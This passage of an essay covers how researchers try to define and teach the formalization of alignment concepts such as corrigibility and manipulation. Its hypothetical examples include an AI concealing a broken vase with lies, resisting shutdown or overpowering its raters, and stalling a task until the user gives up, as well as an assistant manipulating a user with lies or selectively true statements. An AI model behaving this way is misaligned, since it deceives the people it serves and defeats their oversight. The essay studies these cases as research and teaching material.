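Mixing them up can lead to absurd conclusions. In 1945 Carl Hempel showed that a few plausible rules about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. For example, rain in Paris seems to confirm the claim "it rained in Paris and the Moon is made of cheese", because part of the claim is true. If evidence that confirms a claim also confirms whatever follows from it, then rain in Paris confirms that the Moon is made of cheese.

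Suppose the chance of rain is 0.5 and the chance that the Moon is made of cheese is 0.01. Rain then raises the probability of the combined claim from 0.005 to 0.01, so it confirms that claim in the sense of making it more probable. But the rule about what follows from a claim is reliable only when "confirmed" means already probable. The combined claim is still very unlikely, so the rule doesn't apply here.

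### Why definitions split or fail

The definitions of "probability" and "confirms" each split in two because people had been using each word for two different ideas. In such cases, each definition usually fits a use that people recognize once somebody points it out, and people can use each to answer questions that they can't answer with the other. If you ask about the trick coin, someone who understands both kinds of probability will ask which kind you mean.

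A definition may also fail because the mathematics cannot express the idea. For example, no ordinary utility function can represent a gap in someone's preferences. One check is to restate the idea in a different kind of mathematics and see whether the difficulty remains.

Some disagreements between definitions come from an arbitrary choice of notation. For example, the digits of 18 add up to 9 in decimal but to 2 in binary, where 18 is written as 10010. However, 18 is divisible by 3 in any notation. *Varieties of confluence arguments, part 1* (Chen, 2026) uses "coding invariance" to mean the assurance that a mathematical result is not an artefact of how someone coded the objects.

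Definitions in alignment do not always have this property. For example, under the maximum entropy measure of goal-directedness, a mouse that always turns left towards its cheese scores 1 bit if the possible actions are "left" and "right". If a researcher instead records "left along the wall" and "left along the middle" as separate actions, and the mouse uses each half the time, the score falls to about 0.58 bits, even though the mouse is just as interested in cheese. Two researchers who got these different scores would have no reason to conclude that goal-directedness is two concepts.

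Sometimes a definition fails by its author's own standards because the author made a mistake, and fixing it doesn't require changing the concept or the kind of mathematics. Harms's minus sign looks like such a mistake, since he never wanted a measure that rewards ruin, and removing one term stops the ruinous rule from winning. But both repairs he considered have faults of their own, so part of the difficulty may lie in the idea of power itself, or in comparing what people do with what they would have done with other values.

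One person's failure to define something is weak evidence that nobody can, especially if that person is a student who has spent an afternoon on it. The failure may come from a lack of skill rather than a limit of the mathematics. In the early 1930s the logician Alonzo Church was developing the lambda calculus, a system for calculating by repeated substitution. Chen recounts that, according to his student Stephen Kleene, Church had almost convinced himself that the system could not define the function that takes each number to the one before it, such as 5 to 4. Kleene worked out a definition in 1932.

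### Computability, where the definitions agreed

Kleene then found that every calculation he tried could be done in the lambda calculus, and Church came to believe that it captured the whole informal idea of an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes such a method as a finite list of exact instructions that produces the result in a finite number of steps. A person with only pencil and paper must be able to carry it out, at least in principle, without insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication is an example.

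In 1936 Church proposed an exact definition of what people can calculate in this way. He gave it in two forms, one using the lambda calculus and one using recursive functions, which Kurt Gödel and others had developed. Alan Turing independently defined the same idea using an imaginary machine that follows a table of simple instructions. The three definitions look different, but Church, Kleene and Turing proved that they define the same functions of the positive whole numbers.

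This agreement is good evidence that the result does not depend on the choice of notation. It is weaker evidence that the definitions capture the informal idea, because they might all leave out the same thing, especially if they share a common source.

Gödel seems to have wanted more than agreement. He called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and was not convinced that his own recursive functions covered every case. According to Kleene, only Turing's formulation persuaded him. Turing had started from what a human clerk does when calculating by rote, so people could compare the definition with the activity it was supposed to describe.

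Emil Post, who had devised a similar machine, thought Church was wrong to present the proposal as a definition. Post called it a working hypothesis and warned that disguising it as a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". The same warning applies to someone who names a formula "corrigibility" and then stops checking whether it matches the concept.

Gödel later described Turing's definition as both correct and unique. On Carnap's account, no explication can be both. Computability gives some support to Gödel's view that an informal idea can have one right definition, but probability shows that not every idea has one.

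The definitions of optimization in alignment research have not converged, since they disagree even about whether a bottle cap is an optimizer. This is weaker evidence of a gap in understanding than it seems, because the definitions had different purposes. Yudkowsky wanted to measure how improbable a result is, while Hubinger and colleagues wanted to describe a danger inside neural networks. By contrast, Chen points out that the definitions of computability had a common goal, and that two of David Hilbert's problems, which asked for mechanical methods, depended on reaching it. A fairer test would be to agree on one purpose for a definition of optimization and then have several people write definitions for it independently.

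### Concepts that nobody has managed to define

Small children can tell cats from dogs, though few adults could write down a rule that gets every case right. People who fail to define corrigibility might likewise be able to recognize it.

Harms gives one reason to think so. He suspects that the parts of corrigibility depend on each other, so trying to get one part at a time, such as accepting shutdown, is like growing an animal's organs separately and then stitching them together. If the half-finished animals keep dying, we learn nothing about whether a whole one could live. On this view, even a proof that no agent of a certain kind can meet a list of separate requirements may show little about corrigibility as a whole. But this argument could excuse any failure unless somebody can also say what the whole consists of.

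Paul Christiano made a more specific argument in 2022, in reply to a challenge to write down principles of corrigibility. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a valuable vase. It might do one of four things:

1. Tell the owner.
2. Clear up the pieces without mentioning them.
3. Make a weak attempt to hide the evidence, and deny knowing about the vase if asked.
4. Put an identical new vase in the same place and back it up with an elaborate web of lies.

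An owner who knew everything would rate each of these behaviours worse than the one before. But the actual owner doesn't notice the fourth, and so rates it best. The behaviours that get good ratings are therefore at the two ends of the list, with worse-rated ones between them. Christiano finds the same pattern when people ask an AI to turn itself off. The AI can comply, resist feebly and get a bad rating, or overpower the people giving the ratings.

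His explanation is that people who still know roughly what is going on will object to small attempts to mislead or disempower them, while a large enough attempt leaves them unable to object. If he is right, corrigible and incorrigible behaviour differ in kind, and the line between them can be drawn anywhere in the gap. A vague idea of being "informed and in control" might be enough, because people's reactions would separate the two kinds of behaviour even though the idea is imprecise. It should also be relatively easy to train a program to tell them apart, since many different rules would work.

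Christiano does not think anyone can yet write down a mathematical space of behaviours in which the two groups are separate. He says that if someone could, the problem would probably be solved. He also doubts that the gap between them can reliably keep a system on the right side during training, and he calls the whole argument a best guess.

One reader objected that the gap might exist only because the behaviours are arranged in a line, and that there may be another route around it. The reader suggested philosophical argument as one possible route. For example, the robot could gradually persuade its owner that possessions don't matter, and the owner might approve of every conversation. Christiano replied that this intuitive distinction is the right thing to argue about, and that merely listing the many ways an AI could deceive people does not refute it.

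The gap also depends on how observant people are. Suppose the owner gives a rating of 6 for a confession, 10 if nothing seems wrong, and 0 for a cover-up they discover. A cover-up that works 30% of the time gets an average rating of 3, which is worse than confessing. But if the owner is so inattentive that even a weak attempt works 70% of the time, that attempt gets an average rating of 7. The robot could then move from honesty to elaborate deception without its ratings ever falling.

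Another reader asked how anybody could use the gap to build a powerful system that stays on one side of it. Harms had hoped that developers could start with a roughly corrigible AI and correct its faults as they found them. In the debate that Shapira hosted, Jeremy Gillen, a former research fellow at the same institute, argued that this cycle of finding and patching faults would not work well as engineering. Harms has come to share much of this concern. He compares the developers to a mechanic who gets rid of a grinding noise in an engine without knowing what caused it. The mechanic can drive the car to check whether the fault is gone, but testing a sufficiently powerful AI this way could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

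## How mentors set and assess formalization exercises

Working alone and in groups, researchers have tried to define corrigibility, and some set similar exercises for newcomers. The mentor has to decide what the student should produce and how to judge it when nobody has a correct answer.

### Two hours, then five

In 2018 Alex Turner attended a social event for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre in Berkeley. Turner proposed that a small group go off and work out corrigibility in two hours. Turner later said in a forum discussion that the suggestion was serious and that more people should try the exercise. Another attempt by Turner, in August 2020, led to something "interesting but wrong".

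Another person in the discussion estimated that people at the Berkeley centre had spent about five hours, over several meetings, trying to sort out the definitions of corrigibility "to no avail", but doubted that this was much evidence that the problem is hard. The notes from the meetings are not public, so nobody else can see which definitions the group tried or which cases those definitions failed on, and the next group may spend its two hours repeating the same attempts.

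### The challenge of 2022

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, and a popular comment claimed that many other people could have written it. Someone asked why Yudkowsky had not challenged them to, and Yudkowsky responded with a related challenge, *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*. It gave readers about a day to write their own principles of corrigibility, for a limited system "meant to carry out some single task or task-class", before Yudkowsky's came out. Yudkowsky's list, written in an afternoon as an instalment of an online novel, came to 2,169 words.

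Participants in the challenge had to write requirements in prose rather than mathematics, at the level of "myopia" (caring only about the near future) or "low impact". The challenge therefore tested their ability to think of requirements but not to make them exact. Several people reported how long they took.

| Stated time | Approach |
|---|---|
| About 30 minutes | Start from an ideal AI that wants people to correct it |
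| About 40 minutes | 15 principles in five groups, including traps and human oversight |
| About 1 hour | Four newly named properties, partly drafted by an OpenAI model |
| 60 to 90 minutes | Kill switches, and strict separation of planning from prediction |
| About 2 hours | An encyclopedia entry on AIs that lack some of the properties of agents |
| 1½ to 3 hours | Report errors early, and neither affect nor think about distant things |

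Some of the answers contradict each other. In one, the AI should avoid reasoning about its user, while in another it should predict what people would think of each outcome and reject any that many would dislike. In one, the AI should not try to infer its user's goals, but in another it should try to fulfil human values while remaining unsure what they are. Other differences were deliberate. The longest answer was mostly about custom hardware, encrypted networks and power switches, because its author expected everyone else to write about the AI's behaviour.

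People were also unsure what kind of thing a principle was supposed to be. One reader pointed out that some of Yudkowsky's examples describe how a corrigible system behaves, while others look like precautions for engineers. Another warned that some good design principles would be dangerous as goals for the system itself. For instance, an engineer may reasonably want a system that stops and reports an error whenever it finds a problem, but a system whose goal is to report errors might create problems to report.

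Even without mathematics, readers found gaps by testing the principles on cases. Jan Kulveit's list of 15 included an AI whose final goal is to stop existing, with its task as the simplest way to get there. One reader objected that a powerful AI with this goal might destroy the world so that nobody could rebuild the AI. Another answer was that an AI should keep its effects easy to undo, measured by how hard it would be to restore the world to how it would have been if the AI had done nothing. If asked to put a strawberry on the bottom plate of a stack, such an AI would move the other plates aside instead of smashing them. But it could also ignore the request until the user gave up and moved the strawberry, leaving almost nothing to undo. Another reader noted that people would give a careful robot thousands more strawberries to move and then a job in a kitchen, so a robot that smashed the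 plates might have less impact overall.

Paul Christiano replied that he did not think the exercise was very useful. He asked what anyone would do with a long list of items like "shuts down when asked", and expected people to judge the answers by taste. Yudkowsky did not much believe in such tests either, and admitted that other people could devise many he would fail, based on things they found easy. One reader hoped that Yudkowsky and Christiano would grade the answers, but the challenge's only criterion was that an answer be better overall than Yudkowsky's list.

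### Exercises in mathematics and exercises in formalizing

Exercises are easier to grade when the student doesn't have to choose the definitions, because anyone with the right background can check the proof. Scott Garrabrant's *Fixed Points* series has about 30 exercises on theorems that guarantee a function has a fixed point, an x with f(x) = x. For example, suppose f is continuous and its inputs and outputs all lie between 0 and 1. Then f(x) − x is at least 0 when x = 0 and at most 0 when x = 1, so it must equal 0 somewhere. Garrabrant considers such theorems central to agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, but says the exercises are not directly connected to AI safety.

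In one mathematical exercise from Richard Ngo's *Alignment research exercises*, 1,000 people own a left shoe, 1,001 own a right shoe, and a pair sells for $10. The student has to find the "core", which is the set of ways to divide the money that no group could improve on by trading among themselves. At least one owner of a right shoe gets nothing and would accept any amount to join a pair, so every owner of a left shoe must get the full $10. In another exercise, the student evaluates a published measure of how far a neural network divides into separate modules, and suggests alternatives. This is closer to formalizing than the shoe problem, because the student has to decide what "modular" should mean. Ngo rated the exercises for difficulty but had not tried to solve all of them. One reader described working out alignment concepts alone as slow and "feedback-impoverished".

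As a compromise, a critic of the fixed-point exercises suggested having students rediscover definitions that are already known to work, such as Turing's machines or Claude Shannon's measure of information. A mentor might ask how to score the surprise of an event with probability p, if a fair coin landing heads scores 1 and the scores of independent events add up. Two independent events with probabilities p and q happen together with probability pq, so the score S must satisfy S(pq) = S(p) + S(q). If S also varies continuously, S(p) must be −log₂ p, which is why Yudkowsky's measure of optimization contains a logarithm. The student does the formalizing, and the mentor still has a known answer to compare it with. However, the exercise is less useful for a student who remembers the formula, and corrigibility may not have an answer this neat.

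Both kinds of exercise appear in applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. MATS's *Agent Foundations* says that one mentor, Vanessa Kosoy, aims to formalize general intelligence and value alignment using computational learning theory, the mathematics of what programs can learn from data. One person who looked at the problems for her applicants thought that two of the three could be answered with tedious proofs that gave little general insight, and asked what skill they were testing. Vivek Hebbar and Nate Soares instead gave their applicants open research questions. *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises* recommends these because they encourage people to notice their confusions and put them into words.

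### Wentworth's workshops and the Dovetail fellowship

John Wentworth, another MATS mentor, taught formalizing as a skill in itself. His *MATS Models* describes exercises he tried in the summer of 2022. In one of them, a student with an intuitive argument works with a partner, the facilitator, to turn it into a mathematical conjecture:

1. Tell a concrete story. Someone planning a party wants ten people, who could all be doing other things, in one room on one night.
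2. Make a claim about it. All ten invitations must give the same time and place.
3. Generalize the claim. To steer part of the world into a small set of states, a system's actions must "point in the same direction".
4. Say what kind of mathematical object each part is, which properties it has, and what exactly the claim says about it.
5. If anything is still vague, go back to the story.
6. "Wiggle" the result by changing whatever the mathematics leaves free, and check that the story leaves it free too.

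In the party example, the host could change the time on all ten invitations from seven o'clock to eight without spoiling the plan, so a formula that works only for seven o'clock is too strict. A formula that accepts five invitations for each time is too loose.

The facilitator asks for examples and repeats the idea back, but does not suggest solutions or argue about whether the idea is right. This is because, according to Wentworth, vague ideas are "brittle", and a listener can easily replace one with a different idea by accident. He also thinks almost no facilitators are annoying enough about asking for concrete examples.

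*Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* is a participant's account of a six-week version. In one session, groups of two or three had about ten minutes to define the boundary of an agent mathematically, with as few assumptions as possible. After comparing results, everyone worked on one group's definition, making it more exact or looking for mistakes. That definition used a notion of power or control, so they had to define that next. Finally, they asked what would go wrong if people relied on the definition. Nobody thought they had found the right definition, but the participant called the exercise very useful and was surprised at how easily interesting ideas came.

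The conjecture exercise went less well, and Wentworth said it was the only one he had seriously mishandled. A conjecture usually needs some properties to assume and others to derive from them. Many participants defined an intuitive concept without claiming anything about it. Someone who has defined "boundary", for example, still needs a claim that could be false, such as "two agents with separate boundaries cannot control the same variable".

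In another exercise, the student writes a program for an imaginary computer that finishes any program almost instantly. The program might, for example, find any mesa-optimizer in a neural network and report its objective. The student can leave functions unfinished, but it helps to specify their inputs and outputs. Because computing time is not a constraint, the student usually gets stuck on a missing definition or method. The participant could not see how to begin, which suggests that a beginner needs an easier version or more help.

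The Dovetail research group gives people weeks rather than minutes to find a definition. *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship* (2025) offered ten weeks, with a possible extension to a year, to about four to six people, from undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers. Fellows would spend the time "finding useful formal definitions of relevant concepts" and regularly meet one-on-one with the group's leaders. Dovetail advertised another ten-week fellowship in 2026. But the group warns in *Our research agenda* that its problems lack well-defined success criteria, so its mentors face the same difficulty as anyone who tried to judge the 2022 challenge.

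### A constructed session on manipulation

In the following invented example, a student wants to formalize "the AI does not manipulate the user" and has about an hour with a mentor.

The mentor first asks for a concrete story. The student describes an assistant helping someone who is about to buy a non-refundable train ticket to visit a friend on Sunday. The student says it would be manipulative for the assistant to pretend that the friend has cancelled.

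When the mentor asks what the requirement rules out in general, the student answers "inappropriate influence". Carey and Everitt similarly summarize corrigibility as following a person's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". The mentor then asks which influence is inappropriate, and the student realizes they were about to say "the manipulative kind".

The mentor then asks what the definition applies to: one message, a whole conversation, or the assistant itself. The student chooses one message, m, and writes D(m) for the user's decision after reading it and D(∅) for the decision if the assistant says nothing. To keep things simple, they assume that the user's reactions are predictable. The student's first definition forbids any effect on the decision:

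- No effect: m is not manipulative if D(m) = D(∅).

"What would you want the assistant to tell this person?" asks the mentor. Suppose the line is closed on Sunday, and the user does not know. If the assistant says so, the user doesn't buy the ticket, and the definition counts the warning as manipulation. The student rejects this and tries again, writing D* for the decision the user would make knowing every relevant fact:

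- Informed decision: m is not manipulative if D(m) = D*.

The warning passes this test, so it separates the two definitions. The mentor asks for a case that separates them the other way. The student imagines an assistant that doesn't know about the closure and says nothing, and the user buys a useless ticket. The silence doesn't affect the user's decision, but the decision is uninformed, so neither definition implies the other.

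Next, the mentor asks for a bad way to bring about the right decision. The student returns to the lie about the friend, which also stops the user from buying the ticket and so passes the informed-decision test. To exclude it, the student writes F(m) for a plain list of the true statements in m, and proposes a third definition:

- Same facts: m is not manipulative if D(m) = D(F(m)).

The lie fails this test, because an empty list would not have stopped the purchase. The mentor asks whether a message can manipulate someone without containing anything false. The student thinks of another user, who was not going to buy today. The assistant knows about the closure but says only that two cheap tickets are left, which is true, and the user buys one. The student then writes down the verdicts.

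| What the assistant says | The student's judgement | No effect | Informed decision | Same facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The line is closed on Sunday" | Fine | Manipulative | Fine | Fine |
| Nothing, because it doesn't know | Fine | Fine | Manipulative | Fine |
| "Your friend has cancelled" (false) | Manipulative | Manipulative | Fine | Manipulative |
| "Two cheap tickets are left", hiding the closure | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative | Fine |

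Each of the three definitions gets at least one of the four cases wrong. The student notices that combining them gets all four right if a message counts as manipulative when it fails the same-facts test or fails both of the others. The mentor objects that the student built this rule from the same four cases, and asks for a fifth case that changes something the formulas leave out.

The student then repeats the case of the cheap tickets with an assistant that doesn't know about the closure. This looks like an honest mistake, but the combined rule classifies it as manipulative. D(m), D(∅), D* and D(F(m)) are all unchanged, so any definition that uses only these four quantities must treat the honest mistake and the deliberate trick alike. To distinguish them, the student has to add what the assistant knows or what it is trying to achieve. Carey and Everitt came to a similar conclusion about intent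 when they considered formalizing the original idea of corrigibility.

Finally, the mentor asks the student for a claim. The student conjectures that if the user already knows every relevant fact, the no-effect and informed-decision definitions agree about every message. The proof takes one line, because D(∅) then equals D*, so D(m) equals D(∅) exactly when it equals D*. The two definitions can therefore disagree only when the user is missing information.

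The student leaves without a satisfactory definition of manipulation, but this is a good result for an hour because the student has three exact definitions, cases that separate them, a proof that all three omit something, and a true claim about when two of them agree. The result would have been poor if the student had defended the first definition by insisting that the warning was manipulative, or had repaired each failure with a vague word like "undue". The mentor can check the work without knowing the right definition by giving the formulas and stories to another student. If the second student reaches different verdicts, the definitions are not yet exact.

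### How learners use definitions

Education researchers have studied why someone who can recite a definition may still not follow it. In a 1981 paper on limits and continuity, David Tall and Shlomo Vinner distinguished a person's concept definition, the words that specify a concept, from their concept image, everything they associate with it. A child who has only subtracted from larger numbers may have "subtraction makes things smaller" as part of their image, which causes trouble when negative numbers appear. Parts of an image can also contradict each other without the person noticing if they don't come to mind together.

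Tall and Vinner asked mathematics students whether the function 1/x, defined everywhere except at 0, is continuous. Most said no, often because the graph is in two pieces. It does meet the formal definition, because it is continuous at every point where it is defined. A student who thinks of manipulation sometimes as lying and sometimes as applying pressure may have a similar conflict. A mentor's test cases bring the two ideas to mind together, but unlike a mathematics teacher, the mentor usually can't then point to an accepted definition.

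Barbara Edwards and Michael Ward reported in 2004 that some undergraduates could state and explain a definition correctly and still reason from their concept image when the two conflicted. Edwards and Ward also distinguished definitions that report how people use a word from definitions that stipulate how it will be used. Formalization exercises are confusing because they involve both kinds. An intuition about the warning counted as evidence when the student rejected the no-effect definition, but intuitions about manipulation did not count in the one-line proof, because the proof was about the formulas as written.

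Education research gives some support to Wentworth's insistence on examples. In 1997 Randall Dahlberg and David Housman gave 11 undergraduates an unfamiliar definition, which called a function "fine" if it equals 0 at every whole number. Students who made up their own examples generally understood the concept better, but they may have been stronger students to begin with, and they were learning a definition instead of constructing one. In a 2014 paper, Michael Oehrtman, Craig Swinyard and Jason Martin studied a pair of calculus students who reinvented the definition of convergence for sequences. The students drew sequences that converged and others that didn't, wrote a definition, and revised it whenever it misclassified one of their drawings. This shows that beginners can construct a definition with close guidance, but the researchers already knew the definition they were guiding the students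 towards.

There appear to be no comparable data on alignment trainees. Wentworth does not know how often people should repeat his exercises or whether they produce lasting skills, although participants report getting a lot out of doing each one once. *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* lists forum posts and a website as the main external outcomes of the group's first fellowship, and describes any improvement in the fellows as researchers as less visible. The posts show that the fellows produced work, but not how much the fellowship improved it.

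It is also unclear whether practice in mathematics would carry over. *The Math Learning Experiment*, which describes a trial of mathematics tutoring, expresses a hope, but not a strong belief, that learning mathematics helps people build detailed models of their own. People who already have the skill might be more likely to study mathematics. A programme could find out more by giving trainees an unfamiliar concept to formalize before the course and another after it, then asking judges who don't know which attempt came first to count the errors and the separating cases. A second group that spent the same time reading would show how much of any improvement came from the exercises.

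### When to stop, and how not to discourage people

Without an agreed test of success, the mentor has to decide when an attempt has gone far enough. The session on manipulation could stop once the student had proved that no formula in those four quantities would work. A mentor can also stop when the remaining disagreement is about what the definition is for. A student who wants to forbid lies and one who wants to protect good decisions will not settle their difference by writing more formulas. But a mentor can also stop too early, and Wentworth concluded that many of his exercises had needed more time than he gave them.

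A beginner may take a failed attempt as a sign of having no talent. A self-described "total amateur", who spent about an hour answering the 2022 challenge, advised anyone whose list was not significantly better to "take some serious pause before working on anything AI related". One list written at short notice is far too little evidence for deciding whether to work on AI. Another reader pointed out that the people best able to answer were probably too busy to do so in the time allowed. The participant in Wentworth's course who got stuck on a set of machine-learning experiments more sensibly took it as a sign of which skills to consider practising.

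Wentworth also recommends working on famous hard problems, and he has spent at least a month on each of several, including the Collatz conjecture in number theory. Anyone attempting one must aim to solve it outright, even though they will probably fail. This may be good training for someone who expects to fail, but a newcomer needs to know in advance that failure is likely. A mentor can mention the five fruitless hours in Berkeley before the exercise starts, and can assess the cases a student finds instead of whether the final definition holds up.

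### When an AI model can write the definition

An OpenAI model wrote part of one answer to the 2022 challenge. The answer's author could say only roughly which parts came from the model, and did not endorse the result as useful. Current models are far more capable and can give a student a plausible formula for manipulation in seconds, so such a formula is no longer evidence that the student understands the concept.

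*Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship*, a 2026 announcement, describes a similar change in software, where generating code is becoming easy and the difficult part is specifying what the code should do and checking the specification. In mathematics, Project Numina reports that its AI agent translated 90% of a research article into Lean in November 2025. But the concepts in a mathematics article normally have exact definitions already, so the agent did not have to choose between rival meanings, as the student did with "manipulate".

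Mentors can adapt by asking for the parts of the work that a formula leaves out. Before consulting a model, the student could write down verdicts on a dozen cases, with reasons. The mentor could then have the student work out by hand what the model's definition implies for each case. The mentor could also give the student three definitions drafted by a model and ask for cases where they give different results.

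Wentworth's warning about facilitators applies even more to a model, because a model can offer a polished definition before the student has worked out the original idea. A student who asked for a definition of manipulation at the start of the session might have received the informed-decision formula, found it convincing, and never considered the lie about the friend. It would be safer for the model to act as facilitator and only ask questions until the student has a first draft. After that, it could look for counterexamples. It might find the honest mistake about the cheap tickets much sooner than the student did, but the student would still have to decide whether an honest mistake counts as manipulation.
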